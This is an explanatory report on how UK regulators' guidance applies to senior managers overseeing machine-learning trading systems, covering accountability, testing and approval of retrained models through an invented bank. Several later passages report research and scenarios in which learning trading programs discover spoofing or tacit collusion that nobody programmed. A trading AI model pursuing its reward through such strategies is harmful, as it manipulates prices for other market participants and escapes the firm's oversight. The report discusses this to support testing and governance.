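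The Paypers' summary describes one case study on governance, in which a firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI before deployment. A trading firm could do the same, and its panel might well ask whether a system that sets its own order sizes could learn to manipulate prices. But a panel that meets before deployment will not see what the system learns afterwards. None of the law firms' summaries describes a case study that shows the steps one senior manager took and explains why the FCA found them reasonable or inadequate.

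### What the FCA wrote about human oversight

In a separate entry on human oversight, the FCA wants firms to define clearly who oversees a system and what triggers an escalation, and to make the oversight meaningful. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that adding human review does not automatically reduce risk. Firms can rely on the review too heavily and feel safe while the problem in the model or its governance remains. The review can also become a box-ticking exercise.

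According to Mondaq's summary, if a firm depends on a person to catch an AI model's bad outcomes, the FCA wants it to consider whether to change the model, or how it uses the model, to prevent those outcomes.

This is probably the most useful part of the publication for machine-speed trading, because it supports putting the effort into the model and its limits. It also argues against hiring three people to watch order traffic, which might look like good oversight but is weak because none of them could interpret the traffic in time.

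The FCA's advice is less helpful on what the remaining staff should do. In a customer service department, "escalation triggers" might include a complaint or a sign that a caller is vulnerable. On a trading desk, they might be a loss of £200,000 in a minute or a cancellation rate three times the normal level. If the triggers are too low, staff will start to ignore the alerts, but if they are too high, the damage will be done before anyone looks. The summaries include no FCA guidance on where to set them.

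### Whether the publication answers the Committee

The FCA met the Committee's deadline with ten weeks to spare. How well it met the rest of the request depends partly on the type of firm.

| What the Committee wanted | What the FCA published | What remains open for an AI trading system |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive guidance | Illustrative themes and 20 short case studies | Whether any case study deals with trading |
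| Practical guidance | Descriptions of what firms did well or badly | How to adapt them to a system that acts in microseconds |
| How consumer protection rules apply to AI | One of the three parts | Very little, if the firm has no retail customers |
| Accountability of senior managers | Ownership of AI risks from the design stage | How several managers share responsibility for one system |
| The level of assurance expected from them | Reasonable steps to understand and mitigate risks, with expert help | How much testing is enough, and when to repeat it |

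The examples in the summaries concern business other than trading. One firm tested AI-written complaint responses on consumers and found that they were clearer. Another kept a live list of signs of vulnerability so that its chatbot could flag customers who might need a human adviser. A third had to redesign a product built around a single model when that model was retired. The summaries do not cover all 20 case studies, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's covers none, so one of the others might involve trading. But law firms with large banking practices would probably have mentioned a prominent trading example.

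Mills's question about weekly updates gets a partial answer. The FCA recommends that firms consider stronger contractual rights to be told when a supplier changes its model, and it criticises monitoring that stays the same while the system changes. National Law Review also mentions periodic reviews of governance. A head of trading could reasonably conclude that the firm should know about an update before installing it and check afterwards whether the firm's alerts still work. But the manager would not learn whether each weekly version needs its own approval, whether automated tests can replace a human reviewer for small changes, or what counts as small.

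Notice from a supplier also does not help with a model that adjusts itself. The trading firm is then changing the model, possibly hundreds of times a day, and has no outside party to warn it.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's account of her speech, Rusu acknowledged that Mills had looked only at retail markets, while AI was also speeding up analysis, trading, monitoring and decisions in wholesale markets, where professional firms deal with each other. The FCA has separately published findings on firms' algorithmic trading controls, including a review in August 2025. A manager looking for the FCA's views on AI trading therefore has to combine its advice on AI with its advice on algorithms, and work out what to do where neither fully applies.

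### Rundle's criticism and the case for examples

David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argued in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (in the trade magazine Investment Week, 18 November 2026) that the FCA's findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. He seems to be right, at least about the entry on reasonable steps. A manager who had read the 2017 guidance would learn from that entry that the FCA wants AI risks owned from the design stage, but not much else about how it would judge their conduct.

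Latham & Watkins are more positive about the publication. They think it helps firms apply the existing framework, though they agree that firms have struggled to do so with new and untested uses of AI. They advise firms to compare each use with the good and poor practices and be ready with evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. That is probably easier for a chatbot, which resembles several of the examples, than for a trading algorithm.

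The FCA justifies this form of guidance by saying that there is no "one-size-fits-all" approach and that its examples have to be relevant to simple machine learning, generative AI and agents. Rusu said that the material "is not intended to be static guidance" and that the FCA would update it as the technology evolves. The examples also come from what firms already do, so the FCA is less likely to demand something that nobody can build. The FCA uses the same format in other areas of supervision, as the derivatives publication FOW (2026) pointed out in June.

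This is a good argument against fixed thresholds. A rule that every trading model must spend 30 days in simulation might be excessive for a minor change to a forecast and far too lenient for a system that sets its own order sizes. It is a weaker argument against giving a trading example. The FCA could have described a firm that retrains a model every week, explained which changes went back to a senior manager for approval, and said what it thought of the arrangement. Such an example would have created no new requirement, and the FCA could have updated it later. It would also have partly answered Rundle's objection.

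### How the examples may affect managers anyway

The examples are not rules, but they may still count against a manager because they add to the known regulatory concerns that the FCA considers. Since 19 October 2026, a senior manager whose firm has no process for approving AI systems would struggle to claim they didn't know this concerned the FCA. Lewis Silkin expects the areas covered to be scrutinised in future supervision. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect both supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA has detected at more than 200 companies. Lawyers who advise on investigations have some incentive to predict them, but the FCA would not need a new rule to act on such failings.

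The examples may also give managers some protection, because the FCA has undertaken not to act over behaviour it considers in line with its published material. A manager who involved independent experts from the design stage and gave risk staff the power to stop the system could cite the publication in their defence. They would find it harder to defend a particular amount of testing this way, since the FCA has not said how much is enough.

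The FCA last modified the publication's web page on 1 December 2026, after the law firms had written their summaries. Because the guidance can change, a dispute in 2030 could depend on the page's wording in the week a firm approved a model. A careful manager would keep a dated copy with the approval papers.

The FCA may publish more guidance. It plans to work with industry, other regulators and the leading AI laboratories on a framework for agentic finance, covering the identity of AI agents, the authority people delegate to them, how they execute transactions and who is accountable. The Paypers reports that the FCA also wants firms' incident reports to include significant AI failures and near misses, and thinks agentic systems need continuous assurance. These ideas might suit a trading agent built on a language model, but it is less clear that they would cover a small forecasting model inside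 an ordinary algorithm. The FCA has given little detail so far. The Treasury Committee does not appear to have responded publicly to the October publication, so it is not yet known whether the MPs accept examples as the guidance they asked for.

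## Who must take the steps, and how much they must understand

A firm must decide who is responsible for each part of a trading system before anyone can take reasonable steps to oversee it. Several departments handle the system before it sends an order, and each may assume another has checked it.

### Dividing up one trading system

Larkfield, an invented bank, trades UK shares. Its model forecasts prices over the next 30 seconds, and an execution algorithm trades on the forecasts. Every Sunday night, a scheduled job retrains the model on recent data. Larkfield also buys a "news score" for each share from a vendor that uses a language model to analyse headlines.

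Four senior managers have some responsibility for this system: the head of trading, the chief operations officer (SMF24), the chief risk officer (SMF4) and the head of compliance. Below them are certified staff, whose fitness for the job the firm has to check. According to Mondaq's *effective governance of algorithmic trading in wholesale markets*, they include the people responsible for approving an algorithm's deployment, approving material amendments to it and monitoring it. Larkfield has one approver and one monitor. It could divide the work like this:

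| | Building | Changing | Running | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of trading | Decides what the system is for, what it should maximise and which shares it may trade | Decides which changes need approval | Answers for what it does in the market | Can stop it for any reason |
| Chief operations officer | Provides the test environment and data feeds | Controls every release, including scheduled jobs | Keeps the system and its alerts working | Makes sure the kill function works |
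| Chief risk officer | Sets the loss and position limits | Checks that the limits still fit | Tracks exposure independently of the desk | Can stop it over the head of trading's objection |
| Head of compliance | Signs off the risk of market abuse | Checks whether a change adds to that risk | Follows up signs of manipulation | Can stop it on suspicion |
| Certified staff | The approver reviews the test results | The approver accepts or refuses the change | The monitor watches the alerts | The monitor stops it first and explains afterwards |

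No rule prescribes exactly this split. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that firms can structure oversight in different ways, but that the FCA will expect them to explain who oversees an AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it.

At Larkfield, the head of trading is accountable for the whole system's behaviour, while the others each look after a part of it, such as a limit, a server or a check. The head of trading can delegate approval and monitoring, but the conduct rule on delegation still requires them to choose suitable people and oversee them. They also could not easily blame their colleagues if the system began to manipulate prices. Addleshaw Goddard think it unlikely that a senior manager could escape responsibility by blaming whoever runs IT or risk. They are less sure about a manager who approved a tool but had no responsibility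 for its performance afterwards. Larkfield could avoid that problem by recording in each approval who takes over once the system goes live.

### A retraining job that nobody approves

The Sunday job can still go unreviewed, even though the table looks complete. The developer who wrote the job left two years ago. Larkfield's approval process applies to code changes, and retraining changes only the model's parameters, so the approver never receives a request. The chief operations officer's report lists the job as successful because it finished on time. The chief risk officer sees the same limits as on Friday, and the head of trading assumes that someone in technology looks at the new version.

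Then a company splits each of its shares into ten, and the price falls from £50 to £5. The data feed fails to adjust the older prices, so the job trains the model on what looks like a 90% crash. On Monday morning the model makes strange forecasts for similar companies, and nobody at Larkfield can name the person who approved the retrained model.

The firm can close this gap by making the head of trading responsible for the job and having the approver sign off on the retraining process, on the condition that each new version is first compared with the old one. Both would make forecasts for the same fixed set of past trading days. If the forecasts differed by more than an agreed amount, the old version would stay in place until the approver had investigated. Someone still has to choose that amount, and the head of trading should be able to defend the choice.

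### A model that the firm bought

The chief operations officer's team negotiated the news-score contract, which guarantees that scores arrive within two seconds. In March the vendor replaces its language model. The scores still arrive on time, but the new model gives the same headlines lower scores, so Larkfield's algorithm starts to sell more. Operations manages the contract and the trading desk uses the score, but neither has the job of checking what the score means.

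Under RTS 6, a firm remains responsible for trading technology that it buys or outsources, and must know enough about it. However, respondents quoted in the Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), the feedback statement on AI, complained that vendors do not always provide enough information for effective governance, and some said that not all firms have the expertise to examine what they buy. Addleshaw Goddard adds that detailed checks on a proprietary "black box" may not be realistic.

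Larkfield can still test the score without access to the model's workings. Every morning it could send the vendor the same 500 old headlines and compare the scores with the previous day's, which would reveal the change of model. If the vendor refused, the head of trading could limit the score's influence on orders or stop using it.

### What the PRA expects of boards and senior managers

SS5/18, a supervisory statement from the PRA (2018), is the most detailed official text on allocating these responsibilities. It sets out what the PRA expects of the firms it supervises that trade by algorithm. It took effect in June 2018 and also covers algorithmic trading in otherwise unregulated instruments, such as currencies for immediate delivery. It does not apply to firms that only the FCA supervises, but they must follow RTS 6.

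The PRA expects the board or its risk committee to approve a framework that defines who approves algorithms, who keeps the algorithm inventory accurate, who owns the kill function and who reviews incidents. The board also has to understand the firm's algorithmic trading and its most important risk controls, and keep that understanding up to date. It should identify the senior manager or managers responsible for algorithmic trading and ensure their statements of responsibilities include it.

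Each algorithm needs named owners before the firm approves it. The owners are accountable for its use and performance, including whether it has been tested appropriately. The trading desk, risk management and the other control functions each have to consider and sign off the risks relevant to them. The control functions also have to understand the trading and have the authority to restrict it.

Under these expectations, Larkfield would have caught the vendor's score early, at least if it classed the score as part of an algorithm, because the PRA wants firms to test vendors' algorithms before deployment. The expectations are harder to apply to the Sunday job. The approval process has to cover amendments, and the PRA treats any variation of an algorithm, such as a regional version, as a new algorithm that needs its own testing and approval. It does not say whether a retrained model is a variation.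 If it is, Larkfield needs 52 approvals a year for one model; otherwise, the model could change a great deal over a year without anyone approving the result. The PRA warns firms against breaking a significant change into small ones that receive weaker tests, and weekly retraining could have the same effect unintentionally.

The PRA's wording also allows several senior managers to share responsibility for algorithmic trading. If three managers' statements of responsibilities mention it only in general terms, the regulator can question all three, but there may be nobody at the firm who looks at the whole system. It would be safer if the head of trading's statement explicitly mentioned retrained versions and bought components.

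### Why there is no senior manager for AI

Larkfield could have avoided some of this confusion by making one senior manager responsible for everything involving AI. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA and PRA told the Treasury Committee that no such role was necessary. Respondents to the regulators' 2022 discussion paper, rather than the regulators, gave the most detailed public reasons against creating one.

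Their question was slightly different because it was about a new prescribed responsibility, not a new role. Several respondents objected that a firm may use AI in too many places for one person to be responsible for it all, or that existing responsibilities already covered it. Many wanted accountability to remain with the business areas that use the AI. Some thought a special responsibility would depart from the regulators' technology-neutral approach, and two feared it would overburden the chief operations officer, who would probably be given it.

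Other respondents thought a named person would have an incentive to make sure the firm governed AI properly, and two added that regulators would gain a single point of contact. Such a person might well have noticed the Sunday job, which nobody was responsible for because it fell between departments. But they would also be overseeing chatbots, fraud detection and loan decisions, and would probably know less about share trading than the head of trading. The head of trading might then take the AI manager's approval as a reason to stop asking questions.

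For trading, the arguments against a separate AI manager seem stronger. The PRA already expects a named senior manager for algorithmic trading, whether or not the algorithm learns, so an AI manager would be a second person alongside the first. Some respondents suggested a central AI function or committee alongside accountable business areas. At Larkfield, that function or committee could look across the bank for tasks that nobody is responsible for, while the head of trading remained answerable for what the system does.

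### What people in these jobs know

Naming an owner achieves little if the owner can't judge what they have approved. Culley's *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* gives some evidence on this, drawn from remote interviews with 19 people in the spring and summer of 2021. (MiFID II is the European law under which RTS 6 was written.) Thirteen held senior posts at investment firms, including a chief executive, two chief compliance officers and a chief risk officer. The others were three regulators, two specialists in trade surveillance and an adviser on algorithmic trading. Culley prepared topics but no fixed questions, then coded the transcripts to find common themes.

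RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithmic trading and to stay in continuous contact with the people who know it in detail. One senior compliance professional doubted that his firm managed this. He thought very few people outside the front office and the development team could describe, even in basic terms, what each algorithm did. Another said that most compliance staff have no background in algorithmic trading, so they rely on what the programmer tells them. A third interviewee had worked on algorithmic compliance for much of their career but could not read code.

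Several firms kept registers of their algorithms to spread the knowledge. This only partly worked, because even a plain-English entry takes some expertise to follow. One interviewee who worked outside compliance claimed that the front office "would pull the wool over the eyes of compliance people". If that happened at Larkfield, compliance, risk and the approver could all sign on the basis of one developer's opinion.

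Understanding was also a problem among senior managers. One regulator had been urging large brokers to have a board member responsible for algorithmic trading, and had met some resistance. A top-level manager worried that keeping up with developments in the field could overburden the people running the business.

Culley's interviewees generally knew what RTS 6 required, even where they knew little about the algorithms. They could not recall any incident caused by poor checks before deployment. Culley is wary of reading too much into this, and lists complacency and overreliance on vendors among the main threats to firms' controls.

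Culley recruited a small sample through personal and professional contacts. Some people declined because they felt they knew too little, so the gaps in knowledge may be wider than those found in the interviews. The interviews date from a time when most trading algorithms still followed written rules. A compliance officer who struggled to follow a rule-based algorithm in 2021 would presumably find a machine-learned one harder, although firms may have hired more technical staff since then.

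Culley suggests compulsory qualifications for key staff. These would probably help compliance officers more than the head of trading, who needs to understand one system and its limits.

### Whether a manager has to be able to explain the model

Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported that the Treasury Committee's request covered how much senior managers need to understand. The FCA answered that they need not be technical experts, which leaves open whether someone has to be able to explain the model's decisions.

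The argument for requiring explanation is that nobody can control what they cannot explain. If no one knows why a model sells, no one can predict when it will sell at the wrong moment, and the manager who approved it was guessing. HCR Law reports that the FCA does not accept a lack of understanding as a defence. Culley warns that if machine-learning models displaced rule-based algorithms, firms would find it very difficult to observe the accountability principle behind RTS 6.

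Several respondents to the Bank of England wanted firms to use techniques such as SHAP and LIME, which partly explain a model's output by estimating how much each input contributed to it. If one of these showed that Larkfield's model was relying heavily on the time of day, a developer might discover that the model had learned a quirk of the data. But the result is an estimate about one forecast, and the manager can't use it to predict what the model will do in a market unlike any in its training data.

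FMSB prefers checking outputs because firms may not always be able to trace them back to particular inputs. It says firms should compare forecasts with later prices, confirm that a model gives the same output under equivalent conditions, and add independent controls that cap the possible damage. FMSB does not want this approach to weaken accountability. In its case study of the bond dealers' learning agents, it asks for a clear owner of the code and a separate business owner who oversees how the firm uses the agent and the risk it carries.

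FMSB's approach has a good precedent, since heads of trading have always supervised people whose reasoning they couldn't inspect. A trader might have been unable to justify a hunch about a share, so the head of trading relied on position limits and the trader's record. A loss limit works the same way on a model, stopping the system at £400,000 whether or not anyone knows what went wrong.

But limits and performance figures don't catch everything, as FMSB's own case studies show. If a bond dealer's agent learned to spoof, each order could be within its limits and the profits would look healthy. FMSB proposes a separate control that looks for prohibited patterns of behaviour, but this works only if someone has thought of the pattern. In another case study, a pricing tool reads a firm's notes about its clients and recommends a worse price for one of them. Monitoring would reveal that two similar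 clients had received different prices, but the firm might be unable to tell either of them why.

FMSB's members would benefit if regulators stopped asking for explanations, but FMSB is probably right about the trading day, when no explanation could arrive in time to stop an order. Managers need to understand more earlier, when they decide whether to approve the system. They need to know what it is rewarded for and what data it learned from, and a competent developer can tell them both without being able to explain a single forecast. HCR Law similarly distinguishes a model's inner workings from the "pragmatic transparency" that lets people decide how to use it safely.

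### A level of knowledge that someone can test

A requirement to "understand the system" is too vague to check, because a manager can claim to understand it after a good presentation. The FCA's 2018 report on algorithmic trading was more specific. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Risk alert* (2018), senior managers had to be able to articulate the firm's standards for developing, testing and monitoring its algorithms.

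A sensible minimum would be for the senior manager responsible for an AI trading system to be able to answer four questions without notes. No regulator has adopted this test, but an internal auditor could apply it in twenty minutes and compare the answers with the firm's records.

- What may the system trade, and where?
- What is the most it can lose under its current limits?
- In what conditions has nobody tested it?
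- Who can stop it, and how?

A bank can lose more than its trading system's daily loss limit. Suppose Larkfield's system stops trading once it has lost £400,000 in a day, and may hold up to £10 million of shares. Stopping it cancels its orders but leaves the bank holding the shares. If the system held the full £10 million and the price falls another 6% before anyone can sell, the bank loses a further £600,000, for a total of £1 million. Asked how much the system could lose, a manager who understands the limit would answer "about £1 million on a bad day, and more if the market falls further before we can sell", rather than "£400,000".

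When asked how the system would be stopped, the head of trading should be able to say who would do it and how, including whom the monitor calls, whether the monitor can act without permission, and what happens to the shares the bank still holds. "We have a kill switch" would not be enough, because Culley's interviewees used the term for different things. At some firms it meant part of the automated system, and at others it meant a chain of people intervening.

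Most of the answers should already be on file at a firm that follows SS5/18. The PRA expects the inventories to record what each algorithm has approval to trade, any restrictions on it, the current setting of each control and who can change it. It also expects a documented procedure for the kill function. The exception is untested conditions, because firms have to document material differences between the test environment and live trading, but the PRA does not ask them to list the market conditions that the tests left out. Larkfield's developers might have to write that list. If their data begins in 2022, for example, it should include a crash like that of March 2020.

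If a system learns from its own trades, a manager also needs to ask what it is rewarded for. The answers to the other questions would not alert them to the risk of spoofing, but if they hear that "it earns a higher score when its orders fill at good prices", they might ask what else it could do to get those prices.

Some managers may worry that a list of untested conditions would be used against them. Addleshaw Goddard discusses a comparable case, in which a manager approves a customer service tool after advice that it may behave unexpectedly in some cases. The tool serves 95% of customers well but fails the other 5% badly. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but considers the point arguable. A manager without the list would hardly be safer, because the duty of responsibility also covers what a manager should have known. The list is most useful to a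 manager who acts on it, for instance by cutting the system's position limit to £2 million whenever prices swing more widely than in any of its tests.

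## Testing and approving a trading system that learns

Suppose Larkfield's system sends an average of 20 orders a second. London's stock market is open for eight and a half hours a day, so the system sends about 612,000 orders a day and roughly three million between one Sunday retraining and the next. People approve the objective the system pursues, the data it learns from, the shares it may trade and the test results that justify releasing it, but nobody approves individual orders. A mistake in any of the things they approve affects every order that depends on it until someone notices.

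Most of the human judgement therefore has to come before trading starts. A person can still stop the system during the day, but a breach may have begun before they do.

### What RTS 6 requires

Under RTS 6, a firm needs a clear method for developing and testing algorithms, and must apply it before deploying an algorithm or making a substantial update. The method has to ensure that the algorithm behaves as intended, complies with the trading venue's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working in stressed markets. Someone designated by senior management must then authorise the release. That person doesn't have to be a senior manager, and at Larkfield it is the approver.

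The firm must test in an environment separate from its live trading systems. It can use an exchange's or a supplier's environment, but it remains fully responsible for the testing. It must also carry out conformance tests, which check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange's systems. For example, an algorithm might fail because it misreads the message confirming that its order has traded and sends the order again. An algorithm that passes these tests could still make terrible trading decisions.

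Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must set limits on its orders and positions and on the number of instruments and venues it trades. A person designated by senior management must review any proposed material change to the live trading environment, with larger changes reviewed in more depth. The firm must tell the traders in charge and the compliance and risk teams about changes in how the system functions. It must also record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

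These duties appear unchanged since the UK took them over from the EU, although the FCA is revising the rules around them. In a consultation open until 6 November 2026, it proposed removing short-selling flags from the records that RTS 6 requires, according to National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*. This change would affect only record-keeping, and it assumes that RTS 6 will stay in force. The FCA also plans to move RTS 7, the equivalent standard for trading venues, into its own rulebook and to revoke another standard, RTS 8, as A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* reports. RTS 6 may well follow later. For now, managers have to apply testing duties written mainly for systems that follow programmed rules.

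### Where a learning system strains these duties

Regulators require that an algorithm should not behave in an unintended manner. This is fairly easy to check when developers write the trading rules themselves, because they can compare what the program does with what they meant it to do. With reinforcement learning, they choose only the score the system is trained to maximise, and may never have thought about the behaviour that earns it. Larkfield would first have to write down what it doesn't want, such as large orders that the system nearly always cancels, and then test for that.

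A more basic problem with historical tests is that other traders can't react to the system, because it is trading against a recording of past prices and orders. Suppose the system buys 50,000 shares in a replay and makes 2p on each, a profit of £1,000. In the live market, other traders notice the buying and raise their prices, so the system pays an average of 3p more per share and loses £500.

Developers who test a system on recorded market data usually subtract an estimated cost for its effect on prices, but this does not reproduce how other traders would respond. Spoofing works by misleading people or programs into moving their prices, and the traders in a recording cannot react to the system's orders. A system could therefore pass a thousand days of replay without showing any tendency to spoof, then learn to do it in live trading.

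A firm can build a simulated market in which other traders react to the system's orders, but the result depends on the developers' assumptions about how those traders behave. If they model traders who ignore cancelled orders, spoofing will never be profitable in the simulation. It would be sensible to include some traders who are easy to fool, because the purpose is to find out what the system would do if it had the opportunity.

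A system that adjusts itself during the day also blurs the separation between testing and live trading, because part of its development takes place in the live market, where it risks the firm's money and can affect prices for others. The firm can restore the separation by freezing the live version and training the next one elsewhere. It could run the new version in "shadow mode", feeding it live data and recording the orders it would have sent. This catches many faults, but it can't show how the market would react to those orders.

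A small live trial does let the market react, but only to small orders. If Larkfield starts with 100 shares at a time, hardly anyone will notice. The trial won't show what the system can achieve with 10,000 shares, and a system that keeps learning won't yet have learned from trading at that size. Larkfield would need to raise the order size in stages and examine the system's behaviour at each one, even if nothing went wrong at the smallest size.

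### What the FCA found in August 2025

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) provides the most detailed recent evidence on how firms carry out these duties. The FCA examined ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. It read their latest annual self-assessments against RTS 6 and the supporting documents, requested further data, and met the firms to discuss areas that needed a closer look.

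Most firms had formal deployment procedures and a consistent definition of a material change. Many required approval from a wide range of departments. Some made a senior manager approve every change, however small, and some looked for changes that staff had wrongly classed as immaterial. At the weaker firms, the policies were out of date, the definition of a material change was undocumented or the board received no information about deployments. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms lacked a good technical understanding of how the suppliers had developed them.

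Simulation testing varied more. Some firms invented scenarios, some replayed past periods of market stress, and some did both. The better firms chose turbulent periods and quickly added new episodes to their test data. Other firms ran unsophisticated tests or considered too few market conditions. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations.

The FCA was more positive about deployment. Firms released algorithms slowly and in phases, and some sent small pilot trades that staff examined closely. When firms took an established algorithm into a new market, many reviewed it as thoroughly as a new one. This is a useful precedent for retraining because these firms already accept that unchanged code can need a full review when conditions change.

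For a system that learns, the most important criticism is that some firms tested mainly whether an algorithm worked, and looked more thoroughly for misconduct only in surveillance after trading. The FCA wants firms to consider conduct risks throughout development and testing. Leaving those risks to surveillance is risky but sometimes understandable when an algorithm follows written rules, because a developer would normally have to write the abusive instruction. If the system can find an abusive strategy by itself, a test that checks only profit and stability may give the best score to a version the firm should reject.

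The review is limited as evidence because the FCA writes of "some" and "many" firms without giving numbers, and does not mention machine learning. The ten specialist trading firms it covered may also test more carefully than a bank for which algorithmic trading is one of dozens of businesses. The FCA created no new requirements, but it gave each firm feedback and asked for attestations, which are formal confirmations that a firm has done something. Two firms had to provide them, according to *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's response to a freedom of information request.

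Charles Russell Speechlys' *FCA Multi-Firm Review of Algorithmic Trading Controls*, a law firm's commentary, advises firms to expect continued scrutiny and to be ready to show that they meet the standards. The FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) tells firms to "test and validate rigorously before deployment" when they adopt AI and other new technologies. It also encourages them to use the FCA's sandboxes, where firms can try out technology under controlled conditions, and notes that wholesale firms have used them comparatively little.

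### A trigger for fresh approval

Larkfield could treat every retrained version as a material change and have someone approve it. Some firms in the FCA's review already send every change to a senior manager. But if Larkfield retrained 30 models every week, a manager would have to make 1,560 decisions a year and would probably start approving them without reading much.

It seems better to approve the retraining process and compare versions, as Larkfield could do for its Sunday job. That comparison can form part of a broader trigger, which goes beyond anything the regulators have published. A new version needs fresh approval if:

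- someone has changed the objective, the inputs, the markets or the limits;
- a supplier has replaced a component, or the firm's own checks show that the component's output has shifted;
- its orders on a fixed set of past trading days differ by more than an agreed amount from those of the last version that a person approved;
- three months have passed since that approval.

For the third condition, Larkfield has to compare each version with the last one that a person approved. If it compared each version only with the previous week's, the system could drift a long way without setting off the trigger. Say the agreed amount is 10% and the number of cancelled orders rises by 4% a week. No weekly rise would exceed 10%, but after a year the system would be cancelling almost eight times as many orders. Measured against the approved version, the increase would pass 10% in the third week.

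The developers can choose the amount by experiment, for example by training the same model 20 times on slightly different samples of the same data and measuring how much its trading varies. If the cancellation rate ranges from 28% to 32%, a rate of 40% needs an explanation. They should measure order size, positions, the balance between buying and selling, and other behaviour separately, because an average can hide two large changes in opposite directions.

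A system that learns during the day needs testing more often than every Sunday. Larkfield could save a copy every hour, run it through the past trading days on another computer, and return to the approved version if the two behave too differently. An hour is a long time in this kind of trading, so this check would catch gradual drift, but the automatic limits would have to stop sudden failures.

| Event | Does Larkfield's code change? | Would the trigger require approval? |
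|---|---|---|
| A developer changes what the system maximises | Yes | Always |
| The Sunday job learns from a false 90% price fall | No | Yes, if it alters trading on the test days |
| Cancellations rise by 4% a week | No | Yes, in the third week |
| A supplier quietly replaces its language model | No | Yes, if Larkfield's checks detect the shift |
| A rival starts responding differently to Larkfield's orders | No | Not until the three months are up |
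| The system learns to profit from orders it cancels | No | Only if it also behaves this way in the replay |

The last two rows are the serious gaps. The market can change around a model that hasn't changed, and a comparison using recorded days can't reproduce a market reaction that never took place. The trigger would also miss behaviour that appears only in conditions absent from the chosen days. Larkfield could reduce these gaps by running some comparisons in a simulated market and fully reviewing a few randomly chosen versions that didn't set off the trigger. The random reviews would be similar to the search for wrongly classified changes that the FCA praised.

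The trigger might also go off too often. In a turbulent month, it might go off every Sunday, and staff might raise the agreed amount to avoid the interruptions. The senior manager should have to approve any such increase, since it lets the system change more without human review.

### Collusion that nobody arranged

Testing for unwanted conduct requires some idea of what to look for. Collusion is a useful example because researchers have seen learning programs collude in simulations without being programmed to.

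Much of the early work was about shop prices. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that programs using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, could learn to keep prices above the competitive level. A Q-learning program estimates how much each action is worth in each situation, tries different actions and updates its estimates with the results. The programs did not communicate, but they learned to punish a rival that cut its price, which discouraged price cuts.

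Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji applied the idea to financial markets in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). They began with a standard theoretical market in which a few informed speculators know what an asset is worth, other investors trade for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the combined orders. They replaced the informed speculators with reinforcement-learning programs and let them trade repeatedly. Each program was designed to increase its own profit and had no way to contact the others.

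Traders in this market collude by trading less aggressively on their information, which can earn each of them more. In a simplified example, two traders know that a share priced at £10.00 is worth £10.12. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by 1p, and both pay the final price. If each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by 8p and they make 4p a share, or £160 each. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by 6p and they make 6p a share, or £180 each.

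Both are better off if both hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. If one buys 4,000 while the other stays at 3,000, the first makes £200 and the second £150. We would therefore expect traders who meet only once to buy more. Collusion also leaves the price further from the share's true value, so the price gives everyone else worse information.

In the simulations, the programs sustained profits above the competitive level, and Dou, Goldstein and Ji identified two ways this happened. In the first, the programs learned what was in effect a threat. When one program traded too aggressively, it moved the price, and the others responded by trading aggressively for a while, which wiped out the profit from cheating. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of the research, this happens only when prices are not too efficient and traders' information does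 not differ too much.

The second way, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity", needs no threat. A large order loses more than a small one when other people's trades happen to push the price the wrong way. After a few such losses, a program may judge aggressive trading a bad strategy and rarely try it again, so it doesn't discover that the losses were bad luck. If several programs have the same bias, they all trade less aggressively. According to the survey, this can still happen even in efficient markets, and agents that learn from similar data or run the same underlying model may make the same mistakes.

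The second route is in some ways more awkward for a senior manager. An investigator could search the trading records for retaliation and find none, and Larkfield's system would look cautious and profitable.

### How realistic the simulations are

Critics have good reasons to be cautious about this research. The simulated markets contain a few similar programs and leave out most of what a real trading firm deals with, including competitors with different methods and staff who replace a strategy when it stops working. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the work on pricing, notes that some Q-learning results did not hold when researchers added noise, random variation that makes it harder to tell why profits changed. It also suggests that collusion might be harder to sustain among programs that explore more widely, in which case a better learner could be less of a problem than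 a crude one.

Later work has weakened another objection, that algorithms took so long to learn to collude that no firm would have tolerated the losses along the way. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a more modern algorithm in a simulated market with two sellers and found that it could reach collusion within 50,000 periods. At one decision a second, that is less than two London trading days. Collusion was backed by an effective threat in only 36% of the simulations, where learned punishments made it unprofitable to deviate for one period. The sellers were also identical and faced predictable demand, so the result is a poor guide to how often collusion would happen in a share market.

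Researchers have also studied settings closer to trading. Cont and Xiong simulated competing market makers, who quote prices at which they will buy and sell, and found that the gap between the two prices settled above the competitive level. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) modelled a moderately large number of learning traders, so the research no longer depends entirely on markets with two or three participants.

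This evidence shows that several kinds of learning program can reach uncompetitive outcomes in several kinds of simulated market. That is enough to justify a test, although it does not establish that AI trading systems collude in live markets.

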